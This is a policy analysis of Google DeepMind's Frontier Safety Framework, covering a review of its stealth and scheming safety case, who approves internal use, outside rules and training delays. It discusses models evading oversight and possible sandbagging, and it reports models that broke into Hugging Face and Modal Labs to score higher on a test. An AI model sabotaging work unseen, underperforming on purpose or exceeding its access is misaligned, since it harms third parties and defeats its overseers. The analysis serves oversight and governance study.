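Barrett and colleagues reviewed the 2025 safety case with a team of six, each working about one day a week for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering in which reviewers try to find every credible reason to doubt a conclusion. Google clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the team otherwise worked from published material.

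Each reviewer first read the safety case alone, so that they wouldn't all notice the same things. The team then checked its logic, modeled the whole system, identified ways the system could cause harm, and weighed the test results. They also wrote three counter-arguments.

The reviewers praised Google for setting out its argument unusually clearly and for releasing the tests. But they couldn't tell whether Google had used the safety case to decide whether to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had meant it only as research. Phuong and colleagues hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use only within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

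Their most important objection is to step 2, the claim that a model would need exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past ordinary checks and into a sensitive system without anyone having to hide it.

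These accidents are relevant to Google's argument even though it is about deliberate scheming. If a careless mistake can get past the checks, deliberate sabotage presumably can too, and a model that needs to get only one change through doesn't have to stay hidden for long. Knight Capital's loss, however, was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Google could narrow its claim to harm that requires sustained concealment, but the safety case would then cover much less.

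The reviewers also doubted that a model subject to human oversight is much like an employee. A model can act faster and on a larger scale, and can produce more work than people can realistically check. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) raises a related problem in medicine and driving, where partial automation has usually depended on human oversight to limit risk.

The tests were weaker evidence than one might expect from their number. Nine of the eleven awareness tests checked much the same thing: whether the model would realise that it had to change a configuration file. The reviewers counted about three distinct awareness tests and thought only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. Google also had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

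Google had also mostly tested the model in isolation. The reviewers describe a deployed system as having 11 components, including the model, memory, tools, monitors and the people in charge. For example, a model with memory could gradually learn about its surroundings over many sessions, and a test lasting one session would miss this.

They concluded that the results were moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably do the things Google tested, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. They saw these gaps as typical of the field rather than specific to Google.

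### How long a serious review takes

The review took about four person-months and covered only one round. Google would still have had to answer the objections, revise the safety case and resubmit it. Six people working full time could in principle complete one round in about three weeks.

A first answer could come much sooner. Some of the reviewers had never worked on a safety case, yet many of the main problems were evident when they first read this one. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they could have quickly rejected it and asked for the missing information. Justifying an approval would take longer because it depends on every important step, whereas one serious flaw is enough for a rejection.

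Writing the safety case may take longer than reviewing it. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a speaker from Anthropic says the company's comparable report on sabotage took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. The 60-page report includes nine representative routes to catastrophe.

If Google needed six months to write a safety case and outsiders needed three to review it, the process would take nine months, more than twice as long as Phuong and colleagues expected their argument to last. Google would have to start well before a model reached the threshold, or write a safety case that could also cover later models. Anthropic (2025) took the second approach, basing its report mainly on Claude Opus 4 but stating the conditions under which the report would cover a later model. It found that Claude Opus 4.1 met them.

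Barrett and colleagues recommend something similar, with explicit triggers for a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in capability or a wider deployment. Google says only that it "may" update its safety cases based on what it learns after deployment.

### Who classes a use as high-risk?

Google DeepMind doesn't say who decides whether an internal use is high-risk. The team that wants to use the model would have a reason to say its use isn't high-risk, since that would avoid a safety case review. A central office would have to find out about the use before it could decide.

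The glossary's example should settle the clearest cases, but "automating ML R&D" could mean several things. A researcher might ask a model to write the code for an experiment, let it run the experiment, or let it choose which experiments to run. Google can't mean only full automation, because then a model could double the pace of research by doing half of everyone's work and never need a review, even though Google has a separate threshold for acceleration. But if partial automation counts, a lot of ordinary work with coding agents would be high-risk once a model had reached a threshold. Google could clear this up with a few more examples.

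### Pilots and models already in use

The current wording handles pilots fairly well. Under it, a small trial in which a model automates AI research is high-risk from the first day, no matter how few people take part.

Gradual expansion of a model's use is harder to catch. Barrett and colleagues describe how a team might begin by using a model for unit tests and documentation, then give it more freedom and check its work less because it does well. Eventually the model writes most of the software or runs much of the research, and the staff no longer fully understand what it is doing. This could go badly even if the model is aligned, because nobody could tell when it had made a serious mistake.

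No single step in that process looks like a new deployment, and Google doesn't say how much a use can grow before it needs another review. Google could approve each use with limits on the number of copies of the model, what they can access and the kinds of work they do, and require a new decision before anyone exceeds those limits.

A model may already be doing AI research when Google finds that it has reached a threshold. This is the normal case for the acceleration threshold, which depends on past use. Google says that high-risk deployments take place "only after" approval. Read strictly, this would require researchers to stop using the model for this work until the governance function had approved it, though a looser reading would require only new deployments to wait.

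If the safety case took six months, the strict reading could keep Google from using its best research model for that long, so Google would face a lot of pressure to adopt the looser reading. Google could avoid most of the problem by starting the safety case when a model crosses the alert threshold, but it hasn't committed to doing that.

### Deadlines, publication and outside review

Google sets no minimum or maximum time for the governance function to review a safety case. An approval also has no expiry date, even though the one detailed example Google points to was meant to last about four months.

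Google also doesn't promise to publish the safety case or the decision, so outsiders may not know that there was anything to review.

Some of the evidence would have to stay confidential, because a full description of the safeguards could help someone defeat them. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers say when they have withheld evidence, explain its role in the argument, and let trusted outside reviewers see it where possible. They could carry out their own review only because Google had published its safety case.

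Google DeepMind doesn't require an outside reviewer, and says only that it "may" involve outsiders in development and deployment decisions "where appropriate". Outside testers examined Gemini 3 Pro for sabotage, but Google released that model to the public, and it hasn't committed to using outside testers for models it doesn't release.

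## Who makes the decision and which outside rules bind it

No outside reviewer is required, so approval depends on people inside Google. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind calls them "the appropriate governance function" but doesn't say who they are. They could be a committee, a department or one senior executive, and they could differ from one decision to another.

The governance section in version 3.1 of the framework is three sentences long. Google calls its internal structure "well-established and comprehensive", says that it has allocated responsibility for risk across all levels of the organisation, and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures", which it doesn't describe. If a safety researcher thought a model was too risky to run experiments by itself and the head of the research team disagreed, one of them would presumably take the dispute to a more senior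 group. The framework doesn't specify which group, how quickly it must answer, or whether the team may keep using the model in the meantime.

### From three named councils to none

Google was more specific in 2025. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), it gave three examples of bodies that might approve a response plan: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.)

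| Decision | Version 2.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Has a model reached a CCL? | Not assigned | Not assigned |
| Approve a response plan | Corporate governance bodies "such as" the three councils | Not assigned |
| Approve public release of a model at a CCL | "The appropriate corporate governance body" | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Approve high-risk internal use of a model at a CCL | No such rule | "The appropriate governance function" |
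| Review how Google carries out the framework | AGI Safety Council, periodically | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies", at least once a year |

Version 2.0 wasn't precise either, because the words "such as" and "and/or" meant Google could have sent a response plan to any one of the councils or to some other body. But outsiders could at least ask who sat on each council. Version 3.1 is better in other respects. It requires approval for high-risk internal use and a yearly check of whether Google has followed its own rules, though Google doesn't promise to publish the result.

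The top row of the table may matter most, because the governance function doesn't have to look at a model that Google concludes has reached no threshold. For AI research, whoever decides that a speed-up isn't "substantial" also decides, in effect, that there will be no safety case. Google may well refer borderline cases to the governance function, but version 3.1 doesn't require it to.

### What is public about the councils

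In April 2025, Google DeepMind said that its co-founder Shane Legg led the AGI Safety Council, and that its chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and Helen King co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Google doesn't seem to have published full membership lists, voting rules or minutes for any of the three councils.

In its 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google described the Responsibility and Safety Council as Google DeepMind's governance body and said it made the release decisions. Google also reported that people outside the model development team ran some of the safety tests the council reviewed. This put some separation between the model's builders and its reviewers, but they all worked for the same company, and the council's leaders were executives of the lab that built the model. Whether the same council would rule on internal research use isn't public.

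Google also doesn't seem to have disclosed any case in which a council refused or delayed a model. The councils may approve everything they receive, or teams may fix problems before asking for approval. Google could help outsiders tell the difference, without revealing anything about the models, by publishing how many requests the governance function receives each year and how many it sends back.

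Who these people are matters more because they have no precise rule to apply. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and it wants mitigations to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". The governance function therefore has to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for a faster research programme. Executives whose success depends on that programme might, in good faith, decide differently from people who have nothing to gain from it.

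### The move of the AI responsibility team

In late August 2026, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving about 90 people who assess the risks of its AI from Google DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Woo had reviewed the internal email announcing the change, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that the move was part of a wider reorganisation planned for early September.

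The team tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies the psychological effects of chatbots. The published accounts don't mention tests of AI research ability, so the people who assess the acceleration and automation thresholds may not have moved. Even so, the move shows that Google can change whom its risk assessors report to without changing the framework.

Some of the team objected. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises the Journal's report, describes staff worries that the move would make their research less independent and cut them off from the Gemini developers' work, without which they might not know which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in Google DeepMind, and Google refused.

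Google justified the move by saying that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". King, who leads the team, said that its remit wouldn't change and that it would keep its access to Google DeepMind, its computing resources and its headcount, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a report on a Russian technology site. King added that publishing research externally would remain important.

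Google gave almost the opposite reason for an earlier reorganisation. In 2024, it moved its research division's Responsible AI teams *into* Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. Staff were afraid of losing that closeness in 2026. The two reorganisations did not necessarily involve the same people, and both reasons could be sound.

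Global affairs has had a group like this before. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, an early 2024 news report, describes a small team there that checked internal projects against Google's AI principles. The team lost its leader, and Google restructured it. A spokesperson promised that its work would continue in a stronger form.

One reasonable argument for moving risk assessors out of a laboratory is that they might find it easier to deliver unwelcome results when they no longer report to the people who want to finish and use the model. If that were the aim, though, a division whose job is to persuade governments that Google is responsible seems an awkward choice, because it also has reasons to prefer favorable results. An audit department that reports to the board would have fewer such reasons.

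The laboratory's leadership also changed in early August, when Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer and chief AI architect, became the division's senior vice president (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role*). If disputes about a model go to the head of the laboratory, they now go to someone who has been in charge of building the models. If King still co-chairs the Responsibility and Safety Council, one of its leaders now runs a team in the lobbying division. Google hasn't explained how either change affects the governance function.

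### When Google would tell a government

Google's promise to inform governments has many conditions. If Google judges that a model that has reached a critical capability level poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to the public, Google DeepMind "aims" to share information with appropriate authorities where doing so will make frontier AI safer. This may include the model's characteristics, test results and mitigation plans, subject to confidentiality and commercial sensitivity. Version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework had nearly the same clause.

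The clause covers only "unmitigated" risk, which excludes most of the cases a government might want to hear about. Suppose Google finds that a model has reached the automation threshold, secures the weights, adds monitoring, and approves the model for research. Google would then judge the risk mitigated, so the clause wouldn't apply, even though the company would be using a model that can replace any of its AI research teams. Neither an alert nor reaching the stealth TCL triggers the clause.

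If the risk is unmitigated, the governance function shouldn't approve the model for release or high-risk internal use. So the clause seems to cover mainly models that Google has built but can't make safe enough to use, and models already in use when Google discovers the problem. A warning would be valuable in both cases, but Google only "aims" to give one, sets no deadline, and doesn't name an authority.

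A company has some good reasons to be cautious about notifying governments. Detailed test results could help attackers if they leaked, and it isn't obvious which government should hear first about a model that can automate AI research. Google could address both problems by choosing a recipient in advance, such as its home government's AI testing institute, and promising to send it a short confidential notice within a fixed number of days.

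### Which outside commitments reach inside the company

Several outside commitments also apply to Google's decisions, and they differ in whether anyone can enforce them and how early in a model's life they take effect.

| Commitment | Status | Development | Internal use | Release | Must Google follow its own framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Voluntary | Yes | Not singled out | Yes | Promised, but nobody enforces it |
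| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Voluntary, linked to a binding law | Yes, if the model is meant for the EU market | Yes, with the same limit | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No direct limit | Yes, through risk management and reporting | Yes, through reporting | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | In force from January 2027 | No direct limit | Probably much as in California | Yes, through reporting | Probably much as in California |
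| White House accord (2026) | Voluntary | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not directly |

### The Seoul commitments

Google and fifteen other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to keep developing and deploying a model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds. If mitigations can't keep the risk below the thresholds, the companies commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

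As written, this is a strong promise because it covers abandoning a model before anyone has used it. The commitments don't specifically mention internal use, but not developing a model also rules out using it internally.

However, each company sets its own thresholds, and Google's CCLs don't mark intolerable risk, because a model above a CCL can still be acceptable if its safeguards are good enough. The limit that corresponds to the Seoul promise is whatever risk the governance function considers unacceptable, and Google hasn't quantified that for AI research. Google could technically keep the promise by never judging a risk unacceptable.

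The commitments are voluntary, and no authority enforces them or rules on alleged breaches, so the main penalty for breaking them is criticism. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaching them by publishing safety information on Gemini 2.5 Pro late. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with those duties. Google signed it that summer but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe.

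The Code's safety chapter covers more of a company's internal decisions than most of the other rules do. A signatory promises to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. It must always consider loss of control as one of those risks, and the Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that may contribute to systemic risks.

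Signatories must also write a safety framework, implement it, and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. When they put a model on the market, they must report why they consider its risks acceptable, what could make that judgement invalid, and how they decided to go ahead. So the AI Office may know much more about Google's governance function than the public does. Google's sentence about allocating responsibilities across all levels of the organisation closely resembles the Code's requirement, and Google probably wrote it with that requirement in mind.

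The Code gets its force from the Act. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under the Act as adopted, this power began on 2 August 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine would be around $12 billion. Any fine would be for breaching the Act. A breach of the Code would be evidence of that, but Google could argue that it had complied with the Act in some other way.

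If Google trained a model purely to do AI research and kept it in-house, it would have a decent argument that neither the Act nor the Code applied. The Act doesn't apply to research and development on a model before it reaches the market, and one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start) excludes models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. The argument would be weaker if the model helped to build products that Google sold. If Google intends to release a model in Europe, the Code also covers the earlier stages of that model's life.

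### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 comes closest to making a company's own framework legally binding. It has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and they may not make materially false statements about whether they follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, about half a percent of the estimated cost of training Gemini Ultra. Bad publicity might well hurt a company more than a fine of that size.

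The law expressly covers internal use. A framework must describe how the company reviews risks and mitigations when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally", and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. It must report these assessments even when it considers the risk mitigated, so the law covers some cases that Google's own disclosure clause does not.

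SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. This protection could be especially useful for a model used internally, since nobody outside the company may know it exists.

But the law doesn't forbid a company from training, using or releasing anything. It defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, through one of a few listed routes, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model evading its developer's control. Faster AI research isn't one of those routes, so Google could argue that its acceleration threshold lies partly outside the law, at least where the worry is that institutions won't keep up.

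Version 3.1 also may not be the document that SB 53 makes binding. Anthropic published a separate framework for SB 53. Google cites that framework in a footnote of version 3.1 but doesn't say whether version 3.1 serves the same purpose for Google.

Even if it does, Google must do only what the framework's text requires. Google would clearly break the framework if it let a model that had reached a CCL automate AI research without the governance function's approval, but not if it failed to update a safety case after an incident, because the framework says only that it "may" do so. Google can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes any material change within 30 days and explains it.

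SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less. If Google had named the AGI Safety Council as the body that approves internal use, and another committee had given the approval, Google might have broken the law over a formality. That may be part of the reason Version 3.1, which came out three and a half months after SB 53 took effect, no longer names the councils. But councils also get merged and renamed, and Google hasn't given a reason for the change.

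### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (California allows 15 days), with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), published by The Paypers.

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much tougher than the final law. It would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to SB 53. Even the original ban applied only to release, so it wouldn't have stopped Google from using such a model for research.

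Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is similar but adds an annual independent audit. It is the first state law to require one, and the audits begin in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with enough access could check things that no outsider can check now, such as whether the governance function approved a high-risk internal use before it began. But an auditor can't easily check whether progress has "substantially" accelerated, because Google hasn't defined the word, so the audit will probably be most useful for checking Google's procedural promises.

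### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). Google was one of the six companies that signed it. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the terms cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes them more critically as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

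The accord initially had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some with the administration's AI task force in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

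The auditor and the board committee could fill gaps in Google's framework, which requires no outside review and doesn't mention Alphabet's board. Independent directors don't run research teams and can overrule the executives who do, but they might not learn about a particular internal use of a model. The dated commitments don't mention training, internal use or release, so much depends on what each company asks its auditor to examine. The commitments also don't require a company to follow its published safety framework, although an auditor could use that framework as a standard.

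Stan notes that the auditors don't have to finish by any set date. Google could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, then use a new model for AI research for months before the auditors reported on it.

If a company missed a deadline, the government would have little formal power under the accord to respond. The task force that oversees the accord has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. The White House has been considering whether to make the accord a binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

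## Whether any of these steps can delay a training run

Apart from the Seoul pledge and the EU Code, no outside rule directly limits training, so a delay would probably have to come from Google's own framework. Google DeepMind sets out in section 1.3.5 of version 3.1 when it will accept the risk from a model, both for deployment and for "further development".

### The risk acceptance clause

Google has two conditions for a model that has reached the acceleration or automation threshold:

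- Deployment mitigations must have brought the risk of severe harm down to an acceptable level. Google requires this "only for external deployment and high-risk internal deployment, not further development".
- The weights must have the recommended level of security, or Google must judge that their existing security is adequate. This condition has no exemption for further development.

Suppose a model could replace any of Google's AI research teams, and nobody had yet set up monitoring for it or written a safety case. Google couldn't use the model for AI research, but could keep training it if the company was satisfied with the security around the weights.

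The clause for weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation is even looser, because Google requires deployment mitigations only for external deployment, "not internal deployment or further development". Both clauses exempt training, and Google also exempts it for a model that has reached the stealth TCL.

That leaves security as the only condition that could delay training, and it isn't clear that it would. Google says it will deem the risk acceptable if the conditions hold, but doesn't say what it will do if they don't. For deployment, it has a separate rule that external and high-risk internal deployments take place "only after" the governance function accepts the risk, but it has no such rule for development. Google may well intend to stop development it considers too risky, but it hasn't promised to.

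Google's definition says a new pretraining run normally produces a new model, which limits what counts as further development. If this year's Gemini reaches the automation threshold, the clause covers its post-training but not the pretraining of next year's Gemini, which nobody can have assessed because it doesn't exist yet.

The table shows what Google requires at each stage. The first two rows apply before Google finds that a model has reached an AI research threshold, and the rest apply afterward.

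| Obligation | Pretraining | Post-training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full capability assessment | No | No, but a lighter check when a run ends | No | Yes, for a new model's first release (a few trusted testers may get it earlier) |
| Response plan after an alert | Training can continue | Training can continue | Use can continue | Release can go ahead |
| Recommended security, or security that Google judges adequate | Only if Google finds the model at a threshold partway through the run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
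| Deployment mitigations and residual risk assessment | No | No | High-risk use only | Yes |
| Safety case | No | No | High-risk use only | Yes |
| Governance function's approval | No | No | High-risk use only | Yes |

For a model at a weapons or cyber CCL, the last three entries under internal use would all be "No".

Google can do more than the table requires. The sandbox isolation it described for Argon has to be in place before high-risk training begins, so it could delay a run while engineers finish the work. But Google reported this practice for one model, and version 3.1 doesn't require it.

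### A security shortfall

Suppose Google finds during post-training that a model has reached the automation threshold, but its weights have only level 3 security instead of the recommended level 4. On a strict reading, Google would have to stop post-training until it reached level 4, which could take years. But the clause allows Google to judge level 3 adequate, and Google would be under strong pressure to do so.

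The security condition is even less likely to interrupt pretraining. Google would have to test a checkpoint partway through the run and find that it had reached a threshold. This is possible, since Google says that it manages risk on "various checkpoints". But a half-trained model will almost never have "been used" to accelerate AI development, as the acceleration threshold requires. Before post-training, tests are also unlikely to show that it can do a research team's job. The condition would therefore mostly apply after Google had paid for pretraining.

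Stopping at that point wouldn't do much about theft either, because the weights already exist and a capable thief could take them and do the post-training elsewhere. Google would reduce the risk more by deleting spare copies and restricting access than by leaving the model unfinished. A security check is most useful before pretraining starts, when there are no weights to steal, but the clause doesn't require one then.

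### Withholding a model from research on its successor

Google's rule on high-risk internal use could indirectly slow the next training run. If researchers can't use their best model until the governance function approves it, they have to design its successor with less help.

How much this delays the successor depends on what they use in the meantime. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a review takes eight weeks, and that the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. During the review, researchers working without AI do eight weeks' worth of unaided work. With the new model they would have done 12. They are therefore four weeks' worth behind when the review ends, and at the faster speed they would have needed 4 / 1.5 = 2.7 weeks to do that work. The eight-week review delays the successor by 2.7 weeks:

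8 × (1 − 1/1.5) = 2.7

In practice, they would probably have an older model that Google had already approved. If it makes research 1.3 times as fast, they do 10.4 weeks' worth of work during the review, and the delay shrinks to about a week:

8 × (1 − 1.3/1.5) = 1.1

In general,

delay = length of review × (1 − speed with the old model / speed with the new model)

The next table shows what happens to an eight-week review as the new model gets better.

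| Speed with the new model | Delay with no AI during the review | Delay if the old model stays at 1.3x | Delay if the old model keeps up (87% of the new speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 2.7 weeks | 1.1 weeks | 1.1 weeks |
| 2x | 4.0 weeks | 2.8 weeks | 1.1 weeks |
| 3x | 5.3 weeks | 4.5 weeks | 1.1 weeks |
| 5x | 6.4 weeks | 5.9 weeks | 1.1 weeks |
| 10x | 7.2 weeks | 7.0 weeks | 1.1 weeks |

The delay cannot be longer than the review, and it approaches that length only when the new model is far better than the approved one. This is useful in a safeguard, because extra time would help most when ability jumps suddenly. But if Google improves its models in small steps and approves each one, the approved model is always nearly as good as the new one, and the delay stays at about a week even when AI has made research ten times as fast.

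The calculation assumes that the next training run will start as soon as researchers finish their work. If the run has to wait for a data centre that opens in March, it makes no difference whether they finish in January or February. Once pretraining is under way, the chips run at the same speed whichever model helped write the code. The calculation also assumes that researchers can go back to the old model without losing any time, and that Google starts the review only when the new model is ready. Starting the review earlier would shorten the delay.

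The delay could be longer for two reasons. Researchers often use one model to write another's training data or grade its answers, and an old model might be a poor substitute for the new one. The review might also take much longer than eight weeks. If the safety case took six months to write, as Anthropic's sabotage report did, the same formula gives a delay of about 3.5 weeks with the old model and 8.7 weeks with no model.

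My simple formula covers one review. Gould and Bostock (2026), who are researchers outside Google, modelled what happens when a company waits before using every new model. Their paper, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, responds to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future ones. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait recurs with each new model, but it is still modest because researchers keep working with the best model they are already using.

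Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Both sets of estimates come from the takeoff model of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, so they don't independently confirm each other.

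Google's rule would probably achieve less than these waiting periods. It sets no minimum wait, so there would be no delay if the governance function approved a model on the day it was ready. The rule also applies only once a model has reached a CCL or the stealth TCL.

### A decision by executives

Google's leaders can postpone a training run at any time and for any reason, but the framework doesn't require them to. Google doesn't seem to have announced such a delay, but two of its rivals have.

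In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. The delay did not follow an incident. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard than the company had at the time, according to the announcement, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

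This is close to what a strict version of Google's security condition would produce, except that Anthropic acted before pretraining, when there were no weights to steal.

OpenAI paused model training after its models broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs, two companies that provide services to AI developers, in an autonomous attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

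So executives can delay training, and sometimes do. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though this is probably a slight underestimate. The estimate is small because Anthropic didn't stop its research. If its researchers spend the six weeks finding better training methods, the later run should produce a better model than the original would have, which recovers most of the lost time.

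The commercial effect could be much larger. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would give up nearly half its lead to delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. That is a very poor way to slow AI down, but it makes much more sense as a way to get better security in place before there is a new model to protect.

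Anthropic also made a promise closer to Google's rule on internal use. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on improving future models. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. A two-week wait after every such model could therefore delay automation more than a single six-week delay to training would. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström still calls it hopelessly inadequate, and compares it to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

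Nobody can count on voluntary delays in advance. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

Google's leaders have shown some interest in slowing down. In September, Shane Legg told the Financial Times that AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called Amodei's proposal to slow frontier releases without pausing "interesting directionally" and "worth considering". 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report on the same interview, adds that Legg thought people still needed to discuss seriously how to do it.

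It is unclear how much Legg was endorsing. The press reports describe a proposal to slow releases, but Amodei (2026) called for slowing "the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that prompted the question. Slowing improvement would limit what Google's researchers did with an unreleased model, which slowing releases would not, and it might well mean delaying a training run.

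Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, counts Demis Hassabis among the industry leaders who publicly said yes to Amodei that weekend. Google DeepMind then launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on advanced AI. Legg, Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika direct it. Its first proposals include a coordinated slowdown of frontier models if necessary, according to 24matins' *Google DeepMind lance un institut dédié aux enjeux de l'AGI* (2026). But the institute warns that its essays "should not be read as Google's official view", and neither its proposals nor Hassabis's public statement commits Google to any delay.

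### Policies that mention development

Some companies have written a halt to development into their policies. METR compares the policies of twelve AI developers, including OpenAI and Meta.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, defines a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. A model reaches it by being a superhuman research agent, or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeping that up for several months. OpenAI's policy is then to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

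OpenAI's clause is much clearer than Google's. It requires OpenAI's staff to stop development, and its example includes a number that outsiders can debate. But the threshold is very high. A company progressing at four times the 2024 rate wouldn't meet the speed test, and might never have to stop. A lot would also happen while OpenAI waited for several months of evidence, because three months at five times the 2024 rate is 15 months' worth of progress. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

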